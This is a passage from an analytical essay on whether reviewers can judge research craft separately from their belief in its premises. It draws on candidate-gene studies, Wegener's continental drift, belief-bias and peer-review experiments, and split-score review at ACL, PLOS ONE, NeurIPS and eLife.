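Defenders of the earlier work had argued that large studies measure depression too crudely. Border and colleagues simulated a dataset with half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma reports set by coin toss, and found that they would still almost certainly have detected effects large enough for small studies to detect. Their real data also showed a strong effect of childhood abuse, which raised the odds of depression by about 65%.

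The earlier studies were far too small to find the effects that exist. Border and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies of genes and environments from 2000 to 2009 in which the median sample was 345 people. The strongest single variant in a recent search of the whole genome raises the odds of depression by only 4.4%, and a study would need about 34,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

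The samples were too small partly because of the premise, not only because of poor craft. If each copy of a common variant raises the odds of depression by 50%, a study of 345 people, half of them depressed, has about a 75% chance of finding the effect. If each copy raises the odds by 4.4%, the chance is about 6%, barely above the 5% rate of false alarms. A researcher who had reason to expect large effects could therefore defend a small study of direct effects, although studies of interactions with stress need more people. Border and colleagues themselves call the popular genes defensible targets given what people knew in the 1990s and early 2000s.

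The defence weakens as results accumulate. In the same review, 96% of new findings were statistically significant, compared with 27% of attempts to replicate them, and the failed replications had larger samples than the successful ones. We would expect this if journals and researchers were selecting positive results. Many studies also failed to adjust properly for other differences between people. A reader could have noticed these problems while still fully believing in candidate genes.

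Researchers could also have used their combined data to revise the premise. *The Genetics of Major Depression* (2014) reports that researchers had tested almost 200 genes, but few groups agreed. In one of its larger pooled analyses, the best-known variant of SLC6A4 raised the odds of depression by only 9%, and a study would need more than 9,000 people to detect that reliably. Anyone who took that estimate seriously and still ran a study of a few hundred people was making a mistake in how they carried out the agenda, whether or not its premise about the genes was true.

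Unlike Kelvin's calculation, the particular findings had little value once the premise failed. Researchers now expect depression to involve many variants with very small effects, so they use much larger samples. Yet people still publish work on candidate genes. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* (2026), a review of how exercise and genes interact, finds that such claims are biologically plausible but that any single common variant is statistically unlikely to have a large, dependable effect of this kind.

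### Wegener's moving continents

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. He pointed to matching coastlines, similar rocks and fossils on opposite sides of oceans, and traces of ancient climates that did not fit the continents' present positions. He was right that the continents had been joined and had moved. He was also right that continents consist of light rock and ocean floors of dense rock, as Hamilton notes in *A Geologist Way Ahead of His Time*.

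Wegener's account of how continents move was wrong. He thought they ploughed through the ocean floor, driven by tidal forces and by a force that pushes them away from the poles. In the 1920s the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys argued that these forces were far too weak. Wegener also relied on measurements that seemed to show Greenland moving by metres a year, when continents move by centimetres. In *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, Fano and Macchia describe plate tectonics, the theory geologists accept today, as "quite different from Wegener's original theory".

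Critics attacked Wegener's methods as well as his conclusion. INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift* quotes Philip Lake, who wrote in 1922 that Wegener "is not seeking the truth; he is advocating a cause" and was blind to contrary evidence, though Lake granted that he was a skilful advocate. It also quotes another critic who accused him of searching the literature selectively for support. These complaints are legitimate even if his conclusion was right. But NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* describes much of the hostility as aimed at Wegener himself, an outsider to geology. Some critics may also have judged his methods more harshly because they found his conclusion absurd.

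Historians and philosophers still disagree about why geologists rejected continental drift. Pellegrini (2022), in *About the Reaction to Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, quotes Erik Weber and Dunja Šešelja, who think the rejection was reasonable because accepted physics made the theory implausible. Pellegrini objects that they judge Wegener's claims correct or incorrect by present-day standards, then assume that scientists at the time reacted for the reasons those judgments suggest. He reports that many geologists still rejected drift after Harry Hess published an improved version in 1962, and cites a survey in which acceptance was fairly independent of how well people knew the literature.

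In *Plate tectonics*, Oreskes (2011) doubts that the lack of a mechanism explains the rejection of continental drift, and thinks the field was ready for a new theory. The old explanation of mountains, as wrinkles on a cooling and shrinking Earth, was in doubt because radioactivity supplied new heat. To explain matching fossils, many geologists supposed that land bridges between continents had sunk. But if continents float on denser rock, it is hard to see how a bridge made of the same light rock could sink. In 1926 the geologist Chester Longwell wrote that Wegener's hypothesis in its general form promised "a solution of certain troublesome enigmas".

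A fair assessor in the 1920s should therefore have given separate verdicts on whether continents move and on what moves them. The evidence for movement was suggestive and the rival theories had serious problems, so the idea deserved more work, though not yet general acceptance. The proposed forces were almost certainly inadequate, which should have lowered confidence in drift without ruling it out, since geologists had already accepted ice ages before anyone could explain them. The assessor could have praised Wegener's work for bringing together evidence from several sciences and marked it down for handling that evidence one-sidedly.

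Such an assessor would have wanted somebody to look for a better mechanism. At the end of the 1920s Arthur Holmes proposed one, in which slow currents of hot rock inside the Earth carry the continents along. This was close to the flow that Perry had suggested to explain the Earth's heat. According to American Scientist, scientists would have found it harder to insist that continents cannot move if they had absorbed Perry's point. They kept Kelvin's premise that the interior does not flow after they had given up his estimate of the Earth's age, and this may have kept Wegener from getting a fairer hearing.

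### Cases chosen in hindsight

One clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that sound craft guarantees true premises, or the converse. Kelvin's work refutes the first claim, and Bohr's atom would do so equally well. Wegener's one-sided use of evidence is a fair but milder counterexample to the converse. But a funder can't learn from any number of such examples how often skilled work on a false premise leaves something useful behind, because people remember the examples for how they turned out.

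Suppose 1,000 skilled projects rest on false premises, and 20 of them leave something of lasting value. Historians have good reason to write about those 20 and little reason to write about the other 980. Someone who learned about science from its histories would conclude that skilled work on a false premise nearly always produces something of lasting value, when in this example it does so 2% of the time. Similarly, people who defend an unpopular theory like to mention Wegener, and seldom mention the outsiders whose equally unpopular theories were wrong.

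Laudan guessed that for every highly successful past theory whose central terms we now think refer to real things, one could find half a dozen once-successful theories whose central terms we now think do not. He had not counted them in a sample of theories, and the ratio would depend heavily on what counted as a theory and how much success was required.

Hindsight can also distort the cases themselves. Ernest Rutherford liked to tell how he spotted the elderly Kelvin in the audience at a 1904 lecture and tactfully credited him with foreseeing that a new source of heat might change estimates of the Earth's age. An article in *American Scientist* suggests that the anecdote's charm helped spread the mistaken belief that radioactivity explains Kelvin's error. Archibald Geikie, a leading geologist, wrote in *Geological Time* (1895) that geologists had on the whole been willing to accept Kelvin's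 100 million years and objected when physicists kept cutting the figure, though later accounts often describe them as united against him.

Estimating a rate would require choosing research agendas without regard to how they turned out. Border and colleagues came closest to doing this. They selected genes by how often researchers had studied them, including any that might have proved important, and tested them all in the same way. But they measured how often premises held in only one field, which they chose because many geneticists already doubted its findings.

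## Experiments on whether judges can set their own beliefs aside

Huxley, Perry and Chamberlin all accepted Kelvin's arithmetic while rejecting one of his premises. But three famous critics may not be typical, so their example doesn't show how often ordinary reviewers do the same. Experimenters can measure this by giving different judges the same work with different conclusions.

Researchers' complaints about biased reviewers are a poor substitute for experiments. In *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, authors scored reviews of their own papers on a seven-point scale. Although they had nothing to gain from the scores, they gave about 1.4 points more to reviews that recommended acceptance than to reviews that recommended rejection.

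### Valid arguments for things people don't believe

Logic puzzles test conditional assessment most directly, because people have to take the premises as given and judge only whether the conclusion follows. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (1983), Evans, Barston and Pollard gave undergraduates short passages containing such puzzles and told them to assume that everything in the passages was true.

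One puzzle had roughly these premises: no addictive things are cheap, and some cigarettes are cheap. It validly follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, but few people believe that conclusion. If the conclusion is instead that some addictive things are not cigarettes, nearly everyone believes it, but it does not follow, because expensive cigarettes could be the only addictive things.

The table shows how often students accepted each kind of conclusion in three experiments.

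| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| Second experiment (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Third experiment (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

Psychologists use the term *belief bias* for this tendency to judge an argument by whether one believes its conclusion. In the third experiment, the researchers stressed more firmly that students must use only the information in the passage and assume it was true, but the students still got only 43% of the answers right when logic and belief conflicted. In *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, Robison and Unsworth (2016) tested 157 people and also found lower accuracy, as well as slower responses, when logic and belief conflicted.

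Logic still affected the students' judgments, though in the first experiment it did so only when the conclusion was unbelievable. They accepted unbelievable conclusions 46% of the time when they followed from the premises and 8% of the time when they didn't. They accepted believable conclusions 92% of the time in both cases. One explanation Evans and colleagues consider is that people check an argument only if they dislike its conclusion. If reviewers behave like this, much of the distortion comes from sympathetic reviewers who let weak reasoning through, and sceptical reviewers may read more carefully.

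Students who paid attention to the premises did better. In the second experiment, 48 students explained their answers aloud. Of the 29 who accepted the valid but unbelievable conclusion, 24 mentioned both premises, compared with 1 of the 19 who rejected it. Students may have made up some of these explanations afterwards to justify their answers. The students also didn't divide into good and bad reasoners. In the third experiment, each of them faced two puzzles of this kind, and those who got one right were hardly more likely to get the other right (9 of 16) than those who got it wrong (8 of 16). A funder therefore can't assume that someone who once judged an unwelcome argument fairly will do it again.

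### Identical methods with different results

Reviewers know far more about their subject than these students knew about logic, so they might be better at separating a study's quality from its conclusion. Mahoney tested this in *Publication Prejudices* (1977) with 75 people who had reviewed for a journal that championed behaviourist psychology. He sent them a short manuscript about an invented experiment on whether rewarding children for solving puzzles makes them lose interest once the rewards stop. Some psychologists thought it did, but behaviourists mostly denied it.

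All the referees read the same introduction and methods. For some, the results showed that the rewarded children kept their interest. For others, Mahoney swapped the labels and data so that the same graph showed the rewarded children doing worst. The remaining referees received mixed results or none. He got 67 reviews back and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 6:

| | Results favour behaviourists | Results go against them | No results |
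|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

A typing error provided more evidence. The manuscript described dividing eight children equally into three groups, which is impossible. Of the referees who saw favourable results, 25% pointed this out, compared with 71% of those who saw unfavourable ones. The groups were small, and these percentages correspond to about 3 of 12 referees and 10 of 14.

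The referees' ratings of relevance hardly changed, while their ratings of methods changed a lot. A defender of the craft view might have expected them to argue about importance and agree about methods. But this is a special case, because both camps already cared about the question, and an unwelcome answer does not make a question less relevant.

Mahoney's experiment has other weaknesses. He inferred the referees' beliefs from the journal they reviewed for. His planned comparison of the methods ratings was statistically significant, but a test across all five groups was not. The referees also showed almost no agreement in their methods ratings (0.03, where 1 would be perfect), though they had expected about 0.69.

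In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 participants what they believed about a study's outcome before letting them read the report. Participants whose belief matched the result rated the methods more highly and found the results more important and interesting.

An older experiment gives the craft view more support. Abramowitz, Gomes and Abramowitz (1975) sent referees a brief report comparing the psychological well-being of student political activists with that of other students. The report had two versions, identical except that "activists" and "nonactivists" changed places in the results and discussion. The referees' politics sometimes affected whether they thought the report deserved publication, but had little effect on how they rated it against specific criteria of scientific quality.

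Mahoney asked for one rating of the methods as a whole. A referee's opinion of the conclusion may have less effect on the answer to a narrower question, such as whether the two groups of students were comparable. The mostly null result could also mean that the ratings were too crude to reveal a difference. If narrow questions do help, they give assessors an easy way to judge craft better.

### Parapsychologists and sceptics

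Before studying scientists who disagreed about something more basic than the effect of rewards, Jonathan Koehler (1993) ran a laboratory experiment with 297 advanced graduate students. He gave them weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues and then showed them studies. MacCoun (1998) reports in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* that the students rated studies more favourably when the results fitted those beliefs, especially when the beliefs were strong.

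The blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013) describes Koehler's second experiment, in which he wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics and asked each to evaluate an invented but realistic study of telepathy. Versions of the study had either good or poor methods and either positive or negative results. The methods differed in how the experimenters randomised, how they kept sender and receiver apart, and whether the study's judges were blind to the right answer. About 38% of the parapsychologists (roughly 74 people) and 30% of the sceptics (roughly 39) replied.

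Both camps gave higher ratings to studies that agreed with them. This tendency was somewhat stronger among the sceptics, though the difference was only marginally significant. In their written comments, however, the sceptics criticised the well-designed study less than the badly designed one, while the parapsychologists criticised both equally. So the sceptics could still tell good methods from bad, even though their ratings depended more on the result. These comparisons between the camps are not very reliable, because about 39 sceptics were spread over four versions.

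The best-known experiment of this type used 24 students who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. According to MacCoun, Charles Lord and colleagues showed them two invented studies in 1979, one suggesting that executions deter murder and one suggesting that they don't. The studies used different methods, and for half the students the researchers swapped which method went with which finding. Students on each side preferred whichever study supported their view, and praised or attacked the same method depending on its result. They also said that reading the mixed evidence had made their views more extreme.

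Only part of this has held up well. Later researchers repeatedly found the bias in ratings among people with extreme views, but had trouble reproducing it among moderates. In several studies, the shift towards more extreme views appeared only when people described how their own opinions had changed. Neutral raters who read participants' essays saw no significant polarisation.

Recent work on everyday political arguments has had similar results. Researchers wrote nearly identical arguments for opposite sides, and participants preferred the version for their own side, according to PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*. Participants still usually rated arguments higher when the evidence was better. FORRT's *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of this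 work.

### When a surprising result is a good reason for doubt

Koehler asked whether the scientists in his experiments had done anything wrong. If a reader has good reason to think something is impossible, a study that seems to find it probably has a flaw, so becoming more suspicious of the methods after seeing the result may be good reasoning.

Suppose a telepathy study looks well designed, and every reader thinks there is a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw, such as a way for the receiver to overhear the sender. A flawed study produces a positive result half the time, whether or not telepathy exists. A sound one produces a positive result 80% of the time if telepathy exists and 5% of the time if it doesn't. A believer puts the probability of telepathy at 90%, and a sceptic puts it at 1%.

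The result is positive. If *s* is the probability that a reader gave to a positive result from a sound study, Bayes' rule makes the probability of a hidden flaw

0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × *s*).

For the believer, *s* is about 0.73 and the probability of a flaw falls to 7%. For the sceptic, *s* is about 0.06 and the probability rises to 49%. Although neither has made a mistake, they now disagree sharply about a method they judged identically an hour earlier.

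This excuses some of what the experimenters found. It may even excuse part of the difference in how many referees noticed Mahoney's typing error, since a suspicious reader has reason to look harder. But it applies only to flaws that readers can't see, so it doesn't excuse them for marking down a fully described procedure or overlooking a mistake in a study they like.

The positive result should also change the sceptic's view a little, raising their probability that telepathy exists from 1% to about 8% in the example. A sceptic who dismissed the study and became more certain that telepathy is impossible would be making an error. Lord and colleagues thought their students' main error was of this kind, because the students used the evidence to strengthen the same belief that had led them to discount it.

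The Bayesian defence is also much weaker when someone asks for a conditional assessment. If the sceptic assumes, for the sake of argument, that telepathy exists, *s* becomes 0.8 and the probability of a flaw drops to about 6%, slightly below the believer's figure. A sceptic who still answered 49% would not be making that assumption. So prior belief can properly affect whether someone trusts a study, but there is much less justification for letting it affect their judgement of the researcher's skill.

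MacCoun describes another legitimate source of disagreement. Someone who must accept or reject a claim needs a probability threshold, which should equal the harm of wrongly accepting the claim divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of wrongly rejecting it. A reader who thinks wrong acceptance is four times as bad should require a probability of 80%, and one who thinks the two errors are equally bad should require 50%. If both put the probability at 70%, the first will reject the claim and the second will accept it. Their different thresholds do not justify judging the strength of the evidence differently.

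In *Entertaining without endorsing*, Schooler, Baumgart and Franklin (2018) also use Bayes' theorem to argue that scientists can reasonably disagree about whether claims like telepathy are likely. They think well-designed studies of such claims deserve publication, because entertaining a possibility requires less evidence than endorsing it. This resembles Laudan's distinction between pursuing a theory and accepting it.

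### Papers that find nothing

Several larger experiments have compared how reviewers judge positive results and null results, where a study finds no clear effect. These test a slightly different bias, since a reviewer may prefer positive results whatever they believe about the subject.

In 2010, Emerson and colleagues reported an experiment at two orthopaedic journals. They assigned 238 reviewers to one of two versions of an invented clinical trial, and 210 returned reviews. Of those who read the positive version, 97.3% recommended publication, compared with 80.0% of those who read the version that found no difference. The researchers had planted errors in both versions, and reviewers found an average of 0.41 in the positive version and 0.85 in the null version. The methods sections were identical, but reviewers gave them an average score of 8.24 in the positive version and 7.53 in the null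 version.

Journals' records show much less bias. The *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, one of the two journals in that experiment, accepted 21.3% of 620 manuscripts with positive findings and 23.0% of 235 without them. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* reports no statistically significant preference for positive results among submitted manuscripts. After adjustment for study quality, the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive studies, but the data were compatible with odds ratios from 0.87 to 1.96.

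The records and the experiments can both be right. If authors submit a null study only when it is unusually strong, a journal could accept null and positive studies at the same rate and still penalise null results. Editors may also overrule reviewers. An experimenter can rule out differences in study strength by keeping the study the same and changing only the result.

Malte Elson, Markus Huff and Sonja Utz found a smaller effect when they ran an experiment at a 2015 psychology conference that they were organising, which they reported in *Metascience on Peer Review* (2020). They slipped an invented abstract in among the real submissions. The 127 reviewers who judged it rated it about one point higher out of ten when its main result was statistically significant, and did not care whether it was an original study or a replication. The researchers doubted that the difference would have noticeably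 affected which submissions got in. Neuroskeptic, in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*, points out that an abstract of at most 300 words gives reviewers little to judge except the result. The organisers also noted that their reviewers may have been unusually alert to this bias. (Neuroskeptic, a pseudonymous blogger who writes about such problems, was the conference's keynote speaker.)

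*The Null Result Penalty* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the Bayesian defence explains the preference. The researchers showed 480 economists descriptions of four studies each. In one study, giving low-income students $8,000 towards university raised the share completing a degree by either 1.1 or 6.6 percentage points, depending on the version shown. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the estimate, was 2.9 in both versions, so only the larger effect was statistically significant.

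The economists thought a study with a null result was 14.1 percentage points less likely to get published, a drop of about a quarter. They also rated it 0.37 standard deviations lower in quality and about 0.33 lower in importance. Journal editors penalized null results about as much as doctoral students did. Only 3.4% of the invited economists took part, so the figures may not be typical of the profession.

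Some participants also read a forecast by experts. If economists marked down null results because the results surprised them, the penalty should have shrunk when experts had predicted no effect, but it did not detectably shrink. When experts had predicted a large effect, the penalty on the chance of publication grew by 6.3 points, but ratings of quality did not clearly change. In a follow-up, 95 graduate students and early-career economists rated null results as 1.27 standard deviations less precise than significant ones, even though the precision was the same. Worries about hidden flaws cannot justify that difference, and Chopra and colleagues suspect that people were using statistical significance as a shortcut.

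It is unclear whether experience helps reviewers set their beliefs aside. Doebel and Hassani (2023), in *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, found that beliefs about a hypothesis swayed psychological scientists more than undergraduates, although only graduate students and faculty recognised weak experimental results. By contrast, Hermer and Irwin (2023), in *How prior and p-value heuristics are used when interpreting data*, report that the most experienced biologists relied less on strong prior beliefs than beginners did. But seeing a p-value, the usual measure of statistical significance, led biologists at every level to see a strong result in an ambiguous graph.

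### Reviewing a study before it has results

If seeing the results distorts how reviewers judge the methods, they could judge the methods first. Mahoney suggested this in 1977, and some journals now do it with *registered reports*. Researchers submit their question and planned methods before they have results. Reviewers can ask for changes while these are still easy to make. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the study whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan.

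*Preventing the ends from justifying the means* discusses withholding results from reviewers as a remedy for the preference of authors, reviewers and editors for results that support the hypothesis. Authors often don't submit other results. Hiding a finished study's results from reviewers cannot recover unsubmitted studies, but authors have less reason to abandon a study that finds nothing if a journal has already committed to publishing it. Chopra and colleagues also recommend deciding on publication before anyone knows the results.

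Mahoney's experiment provides some direct evidence that this would help. Referees who saw no results were about as willing to recommend publication as those who saw favourable results, and much more willing than those who saw unfavourable ones. Many of the referees who saw no results complained that the manuscript was incomplete. The manuscript also presented the study as finished, so the experiment didn't test whether reviewers improve plans or whether journals keep their promises.

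The telepathy example shows why the order matters. Before the result arrives, the believer and the sceptic both put the chance of a hidden flaw at 10%, so they can agree about the method. They may still disagree about whether the study is worth running, because the sceptic is almost certain what a sound one would find. Registered reports don't address that disagreement. One of Mahoney's referees complained that disproving an insubstantial hypothesis was not enough reason to publish, and a reviewer could make the same complaint about a study plan.

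Judges can also try imagining that a study had found the opposite result. In a 1985 experiment that MacCoun describes, Lord and colleagues told some participants to consider how they would have evaluated the same study in that case. This removed the bias, while telling people to be unbiased did not. Someone assessing research could ask whether they would have called an experiment careless if it had supported their own agenda. Knowing about research methods may also help. In another study, caffeine drinkers were less able to dismiss evidence that caffeine was harmful if they already understood how such research works.

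### Unwelcome results and foreign worldviews

Most of these experiments varied a study's conclusion without challenging the rest of the judge's worldview. Mahoney asked behaviourists to evaluate a study in their own field that used familiar methods but reported a finding they disliked. Someone judging a rival agenda, as AI safety researchers often must, also has to work out which questions would be open and which experiment should come next if the rival's premises were true. Koehler came closest to testing this, because parapsychologists and sceptics disagree about what is possible. But he too asked people to evaluate a completed study, not to choose the next one.

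Neither Mahoney nor Emerson asked referees to assume a premise they rejected, so the referees could properly give their own beliefs some weight. Evans and colleagues did tell people to assume the premises, but those people were students solving puzzles. A more direct test would be to ask sceptics and supporters of an agenda to score the same proposals on the assumption that the agenda's premises hold. If some proposals had deliberate weaknesses, the researchers could see whether the sceptics ranked the proposals correctly, even if they scored them all too low.

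How much this bias would matter to a funder depends on its size, which varied a great deal. Emerson's reviewers scored identical methods about 9% lower when the trial found no difference. If sceptics marked down an agenda's craft by that much, they would change a funder's choice only between nearly equal projects. Mahoney's referees scored identical methods 43% lower when the results contradicted their views. That is close to the earlier example, where a judge's disbelief halved researcher A's score for craft. A funder who collects conditional scores should therefore ask supporters as well as sceptics, and expect the supporters to miss some mistakes.

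## Review systems that score importance and soundness separately

Some conferences, journals and funders ask reviewers to score a work's soundness separately from its importance. A soundness score is narrower than a conditional assessment, but it can still help test whether people can judge craft without being swayed by their own view of what matters. If they can, reviewers should agree more about soundness than about importance, and a paper's soundness score shouldn't depend on which camp its reviewer belongs to.

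### Why ACL split its score

The annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) is a large conference on language technology. Its reviewers used to give each paper a single overall recommendation, and authors complained that reviewers rejected solid work for being unsurprising or too niche. *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier survey in which 54% of reviewers said they had received papers that were in their area but on subjects that didn't interest them.

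For the 2023 conference, the chairs replaced the recommendation with two scores, one for soundness and one for excitement. They wanted every sound paper to be published, the most exciting ones at the main conference and the rest in a companion publication, Findings. An exciting paper with low soundness needed more work, while a sound paper with low excitement had probably gone to the wrong reviewers.

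ACL advised authors to reply to criticisms of soundness, since trying to convince reviewers that "their research tastes are wrong" may not be productive. Here "taste" means something like personal interest. Defenders of the premise view and the craft view would both object, because they think one researcher's taste can be better than another's. But the advice makes sense for a conference. An author has a week to reply, which may be long enough to clear up a misunderstanding about an experiment but not to change someone's worldview.

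### How far reviewers agree

Reviewers can agree often just because they give most papers the same score. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is how much reviewers of the same paper disagree, and *D*ₑ is how much they would disagree if someone dealt out the same scores to papers at random. Alpha is 1 if they agree perfectly and about 0 if they do no better than chance. By a common rule of thumb, agreement is substantial from 0.6 to 0.8.

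Rogers and colleagues analysed 3,847 papers with three reviewers each. Alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.318 for soundness and 0.311 for excitement, so reviewers disagreed about 70% as much on each score as they would have if scores were random. Alpha was 0.318 and 0.348 at two related conferences that had recently used a single overall score. These conferences had different papers and reviewers, but the comparison does not suggest that splitting the score improved agreement.

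Rogers and colleagues were more encouraged by the raw figures, which show how often all three reviewers agreed.

| | Soundness | Excitement |
|---|---|---|
| Same grade, accepted papers | 21% | 13% |
| Same grade, rejected papers | 18% | 11% |
| Same side of the pass mark, accepted papers | 77% | 37% |
| Same side of the pass mark, rejected papers | 37% | 50% |

The soundness scale had five grades and the excitement scale had nine, but this doesn't explain why reviewers agreed more about soundness. For the first two rows, Rogers and colleagues rounded the excitement scores to whole points, which gave both scales five grades. For the last two rows, they reduced both scores to pass or fail. Reviewers still agreed much more about soundness than about excitement for accepted papers, but they agreed less about soundness for rejected ones. Alpha was about the same for both scores (0.221 for soundness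 and 0.233 for excitement).

The position of the pass mark probably explains more of it. A soundness score of 2 meant "borderline", so three of the five grades were passes, and the chairs seldom accepted papers that reviewers had failed on soundness. If 90% of the soundness scores for accepted papers were passes, three reviewers scoring at random at that rate would all agree on pass or fail 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³). The actual figure was 77%. Reviewers agreed more about excitement for rejected papers because so many of those papers excited none of them.

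Rogers and colleagues concluded that it helps to ask more specific questions with more objective criteria. The alphas don't show that this improves agreement among reviewers, though the two scores may still help authors and chairs. Many people were also unsure what the scores meant in the first year they were used. The chairs didn't necessarily want more agreement about excitement, since a field where everyone is excited by the same things might be stagnating.

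The journal PLOS ONE tells reviewers to judge whether a paper is scientifically valid and to ignore its significance and novelty. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) studied 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted there in 2011 and 2012. Agreement between reviewers was 0.19 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement is typically between 0.10 and 0.40 when reviewers also consider significance and novelty, so ignoring them did not produce unusually high agreement.

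Grant reviewers usually agree no more closely. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, cite typical correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 between reviewers' scores. In the Swedish medical fellowship competition they studied, two panels' scores for the same 26 proposals correlated at 0.62, though with so few proposals the true figure could be from about 0.3 to 0.8.

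Low agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are judging badly. If only one of three reviewers knows enough statistics to notice a fatal error, their scores will differ even though that reviewer is right. The philosopher Carole Lee argues in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* that some disagreement reflects reasonable differences over how to interpret and apply a field's criteria. High agreement isn't proof of good judgment either. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) point out in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that two committees would agree perfectly if both chose papers by counting their references.

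Funders can reduce the noise by averaging. If reviewers' errors are independent and agreement between single reviewers is *r*, the reliability of an average of *n* reviewers is

*nr*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With *r* at 0.19, three reviewers give a reliability of 0.41, and it takes 17 to reach 0.8. But averaging doesn't remove an error that all the reviewers share, so a panel drawn from one camp can be very consistent and still wrong.

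### One reviewer's two scores

At ACL, a reviewer's soundness and excitement scores for a paper had a rank correlation of 0.68. Rogers and colleagues thought this made sense because reviewers would probably not be excited by unsound work. But the correlation is surprisingly high given how little reviewers agreed with each other.

Suppose each score has one part that any reviewer of the paper would share and another that is particular to this reviewer. An alpha of about 0.3 means that roughly 30% of the variation in scores is shared. If the particular parts of the two scores were unrelated, the scores could correlate at no more than about 0.3, even if the papers all reviewers thought soundest were exactly the ones they all found most exciting. So more than half of the link between soundness and excitement must come from the individual reviewer. (This is only approximate, because alpha and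 a rank correlation are different measures.)

Some reviewers may be generous with every score. Cortes and Lawrence estimated the size of this effect from about 6,000 scores at NeurIPS 2014, a machine-learning conference where reviewers gave a single quality score. They attributed about 46% of the variation to the paper's quality as all reviewers saw it, 9% to each reviewer's general leniency, and 46% to each reviewer's particular opinion of the paper. If ACL's reviewers were similar, most of the link came from how a reviewer felt about the particular paper.

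We can't tell from the correlation which score influenced the other. A reviewer may lose interest after finding a flaw, which is harmless. But a reviewer who finds the topic dull may look harder for flaws or treat small ones as serious. Mahoney's experiment with behaviourist referees showed that this second kind of influence is possible. ACL's reviewers could have done both.

A single score can lead different committees to very different decisions. The NeurIPS chairs had two committees review the same 166 papers, and the committees reached different decisions on 25% of them. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted. Cortes and Lawrence attributed much of this disagreement to reviewers' idiosyncratic opinions. They favoured clearer scoring of a paper's different qualities but warned against trying to eliminate subjectivity. ACL's experience suggests that separate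 scores give chairs more information but don't make each reviewer's opinion less idiosyncratic.

### What changes when authors revise

eLife, a biomedical and life-science journal, publishes the papers it reviews without an accept-or-reject decision. Each appears with its reviews and a short assessment that rates the significance of the findings and the strength of the evidence. Authors can then revise, and the editors and reviewers may change the ratings. If the two ratings measure different things, better experiments should improve the evidence rating more than the significance rating.

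In *The eLife Model*, Adamson compared the first and final versions of 2,051 articles. The evidence rating improved in 43.8% of them and the significance rating in 20.3%. Adamson suggests that new data usually strengthen a paper's claims, while the implications for a field depend on the research question, which authors can't easily change during revision.

Evidence ratings improved more often than significance ratings even when both started in the lowest category, so less room to improve doesn't fully explain the difference. Of the articles whose evidence was first rated "inadequate", the lowest category, 80.5% moved up, as did 76.6% of those in the next category, "incomplete". Of the articles whose significance was first rated "useful", the lowest category, 44.6% moved up.

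This is good evidence that editors and reviewers don't just give one overall grade twice, but it doesn't show that they judge evidence independently of what they find important. The same people usually asked for the changes and then rated the results, so they may have rewarded authors for complying. Adamson also reports the two sets of changes separately, so it's unclear how often both ratings rose together. If a stronger experiment made reviewers like the whole paper more, some of the improvement in significance ratings could be the same kind of spillover that may have occurred at ACL.

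The sample leaves out 516 articles whose authors had not declared a final version by the end of 2025. In an earlier analysis of 1,291 articles finished by the end of 2024, Adamson and Collings, in *Investigating Changes in Common Vocabulary Terms in eLife Assessments Across Versions*, found that the evidence rating improved in 39.4%. Subtracting those from the later total leaves about 760 slower articles, and the evidence improved in roughly half of these. The articles still missing may be different again. (Both analysts work for eLife.)

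Readers may also not recognize the changes that eLife counts as improvements. In *An empirical appraisal of eLife's assessment vocabulary*, Hardwicke, Schiavone and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people, nearly all with doctorates, to rate hypothetical studies from 0 to 100 based only on eLife's word for each. From lowest to highest, the words for evidence are "inadequate", "incomplete", "solid", "convincing", "compelling" and "exceptional". Only 15% of participants rated them in that order. The words for significance are "useful", "valuable", "important", "fundamental" and "landmark", and 20% of participants rated those in the intended order.

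Most of the mistakes were small, with one or two pairs of words in the wrong order. But the median rating was 74 for "solid" and 75 for "convincing", so a paper could move up a category and look hardly any better to a typical reader. With plainer labels such as "strong support" and "moderate support", 67% of participants put the evidence ratings in the right order. Participants saw each word alone, without eLife's definitions, and only about a third had degrees in the life sciences. The experiment shows that readers may misunderstand the ratings, but it doesn't show that editors do.

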